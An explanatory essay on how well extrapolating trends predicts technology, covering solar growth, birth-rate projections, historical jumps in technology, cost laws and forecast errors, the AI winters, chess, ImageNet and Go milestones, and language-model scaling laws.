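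Annual solar additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, and may fall in 2026. BloombergNEF, a research firm, predicted 649 gigawatts for 2026, which would be the first decline in records going back to 2000 (Energy Connects, *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says*, 2025). SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall to 612 gigawatts, mainly because of policy changes in China, and to grow again in 2027. If additions do fall, the plateau that some forecasters expected a decade ago will have come at more than ten times the level they predicted.

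### Birth rates

The United Nations has made a similar mistake with falling birth rates. A chart in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows each new UN projection leveling off while the actual rates keep declining.

South Korea is an extreme case. In 2019, the UN projected a fertility rate of about 1.1 children per woman there for the early 2020s. The actual rate fell from 0.84 in 2020 to 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024. The UN's method draws on countries, mostly in Europe, where fertility fell below two children per woman and later recovered a little. Using base rates (how often something happens in comparable cases) was sensible, but South Korea turned out not to be very comparable. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Korean decline may now have ended, while rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

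A birth rate can't fall below zero, so the UN's forecast that the decline will end must eventually come true. The same is true of any forecast that an exponential trend will end. The useful part of such a forecast is the date or level at which the trend ends, and both institutions repeatedly put the end close to the present.

### How often do trends jump?

People share charts of failed forecasts because the forecasts failed, so these charts don't show how often trends break. AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies leap ahead of their trends, to judge whether AI might.

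AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, as its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later it reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so this is a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if one of them judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point definitely departed from it.

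They examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them (32%). On average, each trend had about 0.001 such jumps per year, or one every thousand years. That rate may be too low for a modern technology, because the average includes trends that go back to the pyramids and most of the jumps came after 1800.

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts founder Katja Grace traces all the large, robust jumps in technological progress to ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and two telegraph cables across the Atlantic. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a gain that would have taken some 7,000 years at the old rate.

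Some of these jumps came from steady progress that the record did not reflect. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919 because no plane could fly the 1,600 miles without stopping. But planes had been getting faster every year since the Wright brothers' first, in 1903, which was about as fast as an ocean liner. The first plane to make the crossing nonstop was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Someone who followed the speed and range of planes could have predicted this jump. Grace thinks the same was true of the intercontinental missile, because a rocket has to be extremely fast to travel that far.

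The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher fits to past data. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in British warship size. But the warship data fit a hyperbola better, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a fixed date, here the late 1860s. On that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

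The method is also poorly suited to fast trends. If a quantity doubles every year, a jump of ten years' progress is a sudden thousandfold gain, and a jump of 100 years' progress is a gain of 2^100, or about 10^30. The study found no jump of even ten years in its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, but this is weaker evidence against sudden large gains than it seems.

### Why 32% is an upper bound

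AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of developments that might have been abrupt, and investigated those that looked most promising and had usable data. Because this selection favored trends with jumps, the group treats 32% as a loose upper limit for technology in general. It is loose because the researchers covered only part of some trends' histories and may have missed jumps there.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their discontinuities. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He judged that 12 of the 50, or 24%, had a big one. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 of 50, or 8%. He rounded this to 10%, and put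 the chance at about 1% a year for technologies that do have such a discontinuity.

A member of the AI Impacts team replied that a third might be too low. The team had studied eight of the technologies on Sempere's list, seven of which Sempere considered plausible cases of a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three. On the other hand, many of his entries were broad fields, such as robotics, that contain dozens of trends. A field can easily have a jump somewhere even if jumps in any single trend are rare. Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to distinguish between such rates, and that broad and narrow entries in his list had big jumps equally often, at 24%.

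Using three-sevenths instead of a third would raise his estimate only from 8% to about 10%, so the disagreement matters less than the choice of what to count. His figures also depend on one person's quick judgements, and he admitted that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. Another participant doubted that the question was worth asking, because a number that a few specialists have watched rise smoothly for years may still surprise everyone else.

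### Changes of slope

The growth rate often changed around the time of a jump:

| Trend | Event | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 (1956) | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | first jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Warmest known superconductor | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ (1987) | 0.41 °C a year | 5.7 °C a year |
| Books produced in Western Europe | printing press | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years |
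| Brightest artificial light | argon flashes (1943) | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year |

Grace counted sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. She concluded that a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, but called this a quick observation that someone should check. It is also hard to use because the faster rate may end within ten years, as the airspeed record shows.

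### How well does extrapolation predict costs?

Two studies tested extrapolation directly by pretending not to know the later part of a record and trying to predict it from the earlier part, a procedure called hindcasting. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each covering 10 to 39 years. They compared six proposed laws for how the cost of one unit falls. Two of the laws matter most here:

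Moore's law, generalised: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units made, and B, m and w are constants for each technology. In the first law, costs fall as time passes, whatever anyone does, while in the second they fall because producers learn from experience.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. They perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production x grows in proportion to e^(gt), then Moore's law, in which cost falls in proportion to e^(−mt), becomes Wright's law, in which cost falls in proportion to x^(−w), with w = m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

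Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions when the growth rate of production changes, but Nagy and colleagues had no such cases in their data. Solar power may now provide one. Total solar capacity tripled in the four years before 2026, growing 32% a year. If SolarPower Europe's forecast of 612 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026 is right, the total will grow by only about 20% that year. Wright's law then implies that costs will fall about two-thirds as fast as before, while Moore's law implies that they will keep falling at the same rate.

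Wright's law can itself break. *From Sputnik to Starship* tests for structural breaks and finds that since about 2010, the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has fallen faster with each doubling of the total launched than it did before.

### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond wanted to attach honest error bars to such forecasts. They used a model called a random walk with drift:

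log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random amount. Under an ordinary trend line, costs return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, each year's shock is in effect a small, lasting level jump, so the next forecast starts from the latest cost.

To forecast T years ahead, they took the latest cost and continued the average change over the last m years. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, measured in units of the squared size of a typical shock, is

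(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (T + T²/m)

The term T comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term T²/m comes from error in estimating the drift μ, and it dominates at long range. When m is 5, the typical error is about 1.5 shocks after one year, 8 after ten years and 14 after twenty. When m is 16, the twenty-year error falls to 7.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, mainly because shocks are not independent. A year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual one well. The match is not fully independent evidence, because they chose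 the strength of this effect to fit the errors, although a single value had to fit all twenty forecast lengths.

For a technology with typical shocks of 10% a year, a twenty-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about seven. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year with shocks of around 24%, while the cost of American milk fell by 2% a year with shocks of around 2%.

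Longer histories made the forecasts better, at least up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond could test properly. If growth rates had changed often, older data should have made the forecasts worse. The records did include several clear structural breaks, and the results include the errors they caused, but the breaks were too rare or too small to make the method useless.

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices to forecast future prices. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013, and at that rate they would reach about $0.15 in 2030. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. By late 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for around $0.10 per watt, so prices had fallen faster than the trend implied.

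Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies probably makes extrapolation look better than it is. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. But a forecaster partway through one of those records could not have known to leave it out. Of the remaining 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Those records end just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the price of the oil used to make many of these chemicals.

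## What misled forecasters before the AI winters?

Unlike forecasters of solar panel prices, the first AI researchers didn't have decades of data to work from. They had a few programs that solved small problems, and many researchers expected the same methods to work on large ones. When they didn't, governments and companies cut their spending. A period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse is called an AI winter. The first began around 1973 and the second in the late 1980s.

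### Simon and Newell's predictions

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), a speech Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957, made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which people had posed in the 1930s |
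| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | Critics still disagreed about computer-written music decades later |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | Computer models became common, but most theories took other forms |

Simon and Newell had some reason for confidence. With Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic. But the proofs were short, and logicians had proved all of these theorems decades earlier. People who knew the harder problems well were less impressed. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who laughed at the chess prediction, having read about the program behind it.

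*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) collects many predictions from this period. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass people in about 1978. By 1970 he had pushed the date back sixteen years, to 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser also found that popular accounts exaggerate how optimistic forecasters were. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

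Forecasters were optimistic partly because they believed chess contained the essence of human thought, so they expected a program that mastered it to soon master other things. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov, but it could do nothing except play chess.

### The combinatorial explosion

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. If a half-move is one move by one player, a program that looks d half-moves ahead has to examine

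lines = 35^d

The number of possible lines grows from 1.5 million for four half-moves to 2.25 trillion for eight, which is called the combinatorial explosion. At a million lines a second, the first search takes 1.5 seconds and the second takes 26 days.

Faster computers hardly help with this. Doubling the speed adds log 2 / log 35, or about 0.2 half-moves, so if speed doubles every two years, a program needs ten years to search one half-move further. A researcher whose program searched four half-moves ahead in the 1950s might have thought it was halfway to eight, but it was doing less than a millionth of the work needed to search eight.

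The same thing happened in theorem proving and planning, because programs for these tasks also have to choose among many options at each step. Forecasters used demonstrations on small problems to predict performance on larger ones, where conditions were different.

### Machine translation

In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating about sixty Russian sentences into English. It used 250 words and six grammar rules. The organisers thought useful translation might be three to five years away.

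Ordinary text is much harder, partly because many words are ambiguous. If each word in a 20-word sentence has two possible meanings, the sentence has 2^20 combinations, or about a million. Grammar eliminates most of them but not all. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of a child who finds his toy box in the pen. To translate "pen" correctly, a translator has to know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen, which the rules of grammar don't cover.

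The US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, in 1964 to assess machine translation. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that none was in "immediate prospect", as Nelson (1967) reported in *Science*.

This careful statement about the near future was correct. But the public and other scientists took it to mean that machine translation was hopeless, according to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996). Substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years, and researchers kept quiet about an interest that had become "almost shameful". Around 1990, a group at IBM made progress with a different method. Their program had few hand-written rules. It estimated how likely a word in one language was to translate into a given word in the other, using the records of the Canadian parliament,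 which exist in both English and French.

### Dreyfus's first-step objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since 1965, thought that researchers kept mistaking an early success for the first step on a continuous path to human intelligence, when the approach behind it might soon reach its limit. He compared them to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. The climber is getting higher, so a chart of height against time would look encouraging until the climber reached the top of the tree.

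The objection shows that early progress is weak evidence about the whole path, but it doesn't show where progress will stop. To show that, a critic needs to identify a specific limit. The combinatorial explosion was such a limit for programs that search blindly, though not for all possible programs. Dreyfus misjudged the limits of computer chess. In 1965 he mocked how badly computers played, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him.

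Muehlhauser considered Dreyfus the most substantive early critic. He guessed he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but said he could not be confident.

### Perceptrons

In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about simple neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. Researchers had hoped that perceptrons could learn to recognise almost anything. Minsky and Papert proved that they cannot do many simple tasks.

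The smallest example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, the perceptron must satisfy

- neither input on: 0 ≤ t
- only the first on: w₁ > t
- only the second on: w₂ > t
- both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights can therefore meet all the conditions, so training the perceptron for longer would not help.

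A network with an extra layer between input and output can easily do this task. Minsky and Papert knew that, but nobody then had a good way to train such networks, and they guessed that adding layers would be fruitless. Russell and Norvig, textbook authors whom Muehlhauser cites, write that funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing, though the proof may not have been the only cause. Anyone who gave up on all neural networks because of the proof was also extrapolating, from networks with one layer of adjustable weights to networks with several. In 1986, backpropagation became widely known as a way to train networks with several layers.

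### The Lighthill report and the replies

Britain's Science Research Council was unsure which AI projects to fund, so it asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months on it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) approved of work on practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but he was scathing about the work meant to connect them, which he called building robots.

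His main general explanation for the field's disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. Programs succeeded only when people had built detailed knowledge of one subject into them. The best recent program, by Terry Winograd, could converse about coloured blocks on a table, but it needed a large computer and was still slow. Chess programs had reached the level of an experienced amateur, mostly because of the human knowledge in their formulas for judging a position. A general problem solver seemed "as remote as ever".

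The Council published replies alongside the report in Lighthill (1973). Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were working on ways around it. They used heuristics, which here means simple rules for choosing which possibilities to examine. Lighthill had objected that the heuristics came from people. Sutherland thought this was irrelevant, because the research aimed partly to find out how a program can use such knowledge. He wrote that nobody could yet know whether heuristics would be enough for large problems.

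John McCarthy, another founder of AI, made the same reply in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, but he also criticized his own field. He wrote that now and then someone invented a general scheme for intelligence and published predictions that depended on the scheme being right. He wished these inventors would be more guarded.

Other methods reduced the explosion without any loss of accuracy. One was alpha-beta pruning, which Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh AI group, listed in his reply. Suppose a chess program has found a move that at worst keeps the game even. It then looks at a second move and finds a reply that would make it lose its queen. It can reject the second move immediately, without examining the other 34 replies. If the program always tries the best moves first, a search of eight half-moves examines about 2 × 35^4, or 3 million, lines instead of 2.25 trillion,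 and chooses the same move as the full search. The number still grows exponentially, but a millionfold increase in speed now adds nearly eight half-moves instead of nearly four.

Lighthill was right that nobody would build a general problem solver in the twentieth century, but he was too pessimistic about some narrower tasks. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters seemed completely out of reach, yet by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

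McCarthy bet £250 that a program would beat the chess master David Levy by 1978, and lost. He was also wrong to think that master-level play would require programs to recognise patterns the way people do, and that better search would not be enough. Deep Blue contained a good deal of chess knowledge, but it relied heavily on examining around 200 million positions a second.

After the report, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities, and the US defence agency DARPA also reduced its funding. But the winter was uneven. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, remembered the decade from about 1975 as "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept total funding up.

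### Expert systems

Researchers sensibly concluded from the first winter that programs need detailed knowledge of their subject, so they built programs that each covered a single subject. These programs, called expert systems, consist of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about such products, and that few experts were still predicting human-level AI in the medium term.

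The most famous expert system was XCON, originally called R1, which worked out the parts and connections for each computer ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). By 1986 it was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year. Other companies expected similar results, but XCON saved far more than a typical expert system. DuPont's 100 expert systems together saved an estimated $10 million a year, an average of about $100,000 each.

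Rules also became harder to maintain as their number grew. XCON had about 750 rules in 1980 and about 6,200 by 1987, and DEC's staff had to change roughly half of them every year because the company kept releasing new parts. A new rule can go wrong by applying in a case that an older rule was meant to handle. With n rules, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could conflict, which is about 281,000 pairs for 750 rules and 19 million for 6,200. The number of possible conflicts therefore grew 68-fold while the number of rules grew eightfold. Most pairs never interact, and DEC reorganised its rules to keep them apart, so the real cost grew more slowly than this. But a company that estimated the upkeep of a large system from the cost per rule of a small one would have budgeted too little.

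Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Ordinary chips sold in far greater numbers and improved faster as a result. By 1987, general-purpose workstations could run Lisp about as well for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and its larger rival Symbolics did in 1993. This part of the bust is weak evidence about AI itself, because customers could run the same programs on cheaper computers.

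Japan's government also bet on special hardware. In 1981 it announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason by formal logic, understand speech and translate languages. The plan alarmed American companies and officials, who started large programmes of their own. The project spent around $400 million and built fast parallel computers for logic, but these did not lead to the promised abilities, and few companies wanted them. When the project ended in 1992, the government offered its software free to anyone.

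Minsky and Roger Schank, who had both lived through the first AI winter, warned a meeting of AI researchers in 1984 that enthusiasm had got out of control and that disappointment would follow. The second winter began within about three years.

### "AI claims are hype"

After two winters, many scientists and investors adopted the heuristic that any large claim for AI, especially for neural networks, was hype. For decades this was usually correct. Some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and called their work machine learning or informatics.

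Neural networks had a revival after 1986, but by around 2000 most researchers preferred other methods, such as support vector machines, which had a clearer mathematical theory and often worked better on the small datasets of the time. This was a reasonable choice because a large network has many adjustable weights, so with little data it suffers from high variance, as did the flexible curves fitted to London's temperatures.

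Conditions then changed as datasets grew and processors got faster. In the 1990s, a standard dataset for image recognition held 60,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. From 2010, the yearly ImageNet competition provided 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, which researchers had collected from the web and paid people online to label. Graphics chips, made for video games, suited neural networks because they do thousands of multiplications at once. In 2009, researchers at Stanford reported that these chips could train some networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. AlexNet, a neural network whose basic design and training method dated from the 1980s, won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin.

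The sceptics' rule depended on datasets being small and computers being slow, though people rarely said so. Earlier networks had failed partly because of these conditions, which later networks did not share, so Frank Jackson's test applies here as it did to the mortgage models.

Sceptics can't fairly be blamed for failing to foresee that neural networks would succeed with more data and computing power. Computers became vastly faster between 1970 and 2005, but for most of that time neural networks gained little from this. Faster hardware had also barely helped programs that searched blindly. A sceptic would have needed to understand that neural networks depend on data and computing power differently from such programs, and few of the networks' own supporters could have said how much of either they needed.

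Some people also kept using the heuristic after conditions had changed. In 2016, four years after AlexNet, Muehlhauser wrote that he had encountered the view that current AI projections were probably too optimistic because AI had been over-hyped so often before.

### Were the old forecasts biased?

That argument assumes that AI forecasts are wrong in a consistent direction. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. They tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might still save them. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

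Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the popular theory that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably contained the same errors as the failed ones.

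Both conclusions later came into doubt. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's dataset did not record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both the expert and non-expert groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

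Armstrong then divided the predictions made since 2000 by profession. Among researchers working on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The groups seem to differ, although the numbers in each are very small.

The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, but only two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of the failures are therefore 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions, even though forecasters' habits never changed. Short predictions fail sooner, so failed predictions should look shorter than the rest. If they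 look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala found, forecasters' habits have probably changed.

Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive look much alike before and after 2000, but the six from before 1980 all gave timelines shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. These six came from people who chose to make public statements, however, and the founders' forecasts were much bolder than those of the field around them. When Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

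Someone can keep predicting that AI is twenty years away without being mistaken. Suppose they believe that AI has a 3.5% chance of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived yet. Their median forecast is about twenty years, and it will still be about twenty years a decade later if AI hasn't arrived. AI Impacts makes a similar point, but still counts the unchanging forecasts as some evidence that people were paying little attention to what had happened in the meantime.

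## Were the sudden jumps in AI ability breaks in a trend?

AI systems have several times done something much sooner than many people expected. Such a surprise is a break in a trend only if some measured quantity left its earlier path. Often the people who were surprised had not been tracking any measure, or had tracked only whether a machine could beat the champion yet.

### Chess ratings

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, he suggested that human players had helped the machine during the second game. But ordinary chess programs had been improving steadily for years, and they continued to. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

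The list uses Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score, per game,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a draw counts as half a point. Every extra 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a straight line on an Elo chart already means exponential growth in the odds of winning. A program that gains 50 points a year needs eight years to go from 200 points below the champion, where it scores 24%, to 200 points above, where it scores 76%. The newspapers report the one match in those eight years in which the champion loses.

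AI Impacts thought only one irregularity was worth noting, a jump in 2008 equal to four years' progress. *performance trends in ai* (2017) links it to better hardware, which is partly right. The Swedish chess computer association moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists kept their old hardware and also recorded a jump, but theirs was smaller by roughly 120 points, which is what the average program on the Swedish list gained at the time.

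The Swedish list covers only programs on standard computers, but Deep Blue ran on specially built chips. The steady ratings therefore don't show how far ahead of the trend Deep Blue was.

### AlexNet

In the first two years of the ImageNet competition, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* put the jump at three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on the scale. The best error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, which give these figures:

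| Scale | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | Gain from 2011 to 2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| 1 / error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

AI Impacts finds the lower two rows more plausible, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

None of the three reaches ten years, but the earlier "trend" consists of only two points, which any kind of curve could fit. If the 2011 winner had mislabelled 27.2% instead of 25.8%, the same calculation on the raw error rate would have given a jump of almost ten years. So AlexNet is poor evidence for or against sudden progress.

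After 2012, the best error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. The better of two people who tried the task got 5.1% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The error rate fell by about 40% a year over this period, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a steeper trend than a one-off jump, although a single year is very little to estimate the old trend from.

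### AlphaGo

A typical position in Go has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and it was much harder to write a program that could judge who was ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo handled both problems. One neural network proposed promising moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a larger version had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, which people had thought was at least a decade away.

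One of those people was Rémi Coulom, who designed the leading program Crazy Stone. But Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, found no careful survey of expert opinion, and several people had been more optimistic. In early 2015, Michael Bowling, who had largely solved a form of poker, predicted that superhuman Go would take at most five years. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage counts this prediction as off by one year, but Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, which would make it off by two. Yamashita was also a little lucky, because progress slowed after his prediction, so a new calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

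AlphaGo also had more people and hardware behind it than earlier Go programs, which came from one or two people with modest computers. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20, and the largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Brundage noted that a version with one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than the best commercial programs. Extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He extended the relation between hardware and Elo rating to the longer thinking time of the coming match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and estimated that AlphaGo would play at about Lee's level. AlphaGo won 4–1 in March 2016.

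Hardware doesn't explain the whole jump. Silver and colleagues also tested a network that chose moves without looking ahead. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, while the best earlier network of this kind had won 11%. Other groups were also making fast progress with neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two or three amateur ranks within a few months.

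AlphaGo was clearly stronger than the recent trend in the best Go programs predicted. We don't know whether it was also ahead of the trend for a given amount of hardware and effort, because nobody ran its rivals on comparable machines. A forecaster could have expected faster progress if a large company took up Go, but would still have had to guess when one would.

### Scaling laws as a rule for extrapolating

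Chess ratings and ImageNet errors are trends over time. Developers of language models also extrapolate over computing power. They train small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict a large model's performance before they pay to train it.

The quantity they predict is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when neither data nor computing power is the limit, the loss follows

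loss = (K / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and K is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. This is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured ran over more than seven orders of magnitude. They accepted that the line must flatten eventually, since the loss can't reach zero. OpenAI later used the method for GPT-4, and reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted the final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

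A developer with a fixed amount of computing power also has to choose between a larger model and more data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes computing power C of roughly 6 × N × D, so doubling the model's size with the same computing power means halving the data. In 2020 Kaplan's group, mostly at OpenAI, recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the model larger. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models at DeepMind and, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion.

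| | Best model size N | Best amount of data D | With 1,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | grows as C^0.73 | grows as C^0.27 | 155 times the size, 6.5 times the data |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | grows as C^0.50 | grows as C^0.50 | 32 times the size, 32 times the data |

The exponents of 0.50 came from one of three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Another gave 0.49 and 0.51, and the third gave 0.46 and 0.54.

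To test their recipe, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on most tests. The reason is visible in the formula they fitted:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. With constants from a later re-analysis, Gopher's size penalty A/N^α is 0.05 and its data penalty B/D^β is 0.13. Both penalties are 0.08 for Chinchilla, so the loss above E falls from 0.18 to 0.16. The best model size N for a compute budget C grows as C^(β/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that α and β are nearly equal, so the exponent is about one half and the best number of tokens per parameter hardly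 changes with scale. That number was 20 for Chinchilla, while GPT-3 had used fewer than two.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, re-analyzes the third method and revises its exponent from 0.46 to 0.51. Others have confirmed that model size and data should grow together, although better data seems to reduce the number of tokens needed.

### Why the first recipe was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, had led Kaplan's group to underestimate how well models perform when trained on small amounts of data. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group used one long schedule for every model, so models they judged early in training had not yet benefited from the reduction.

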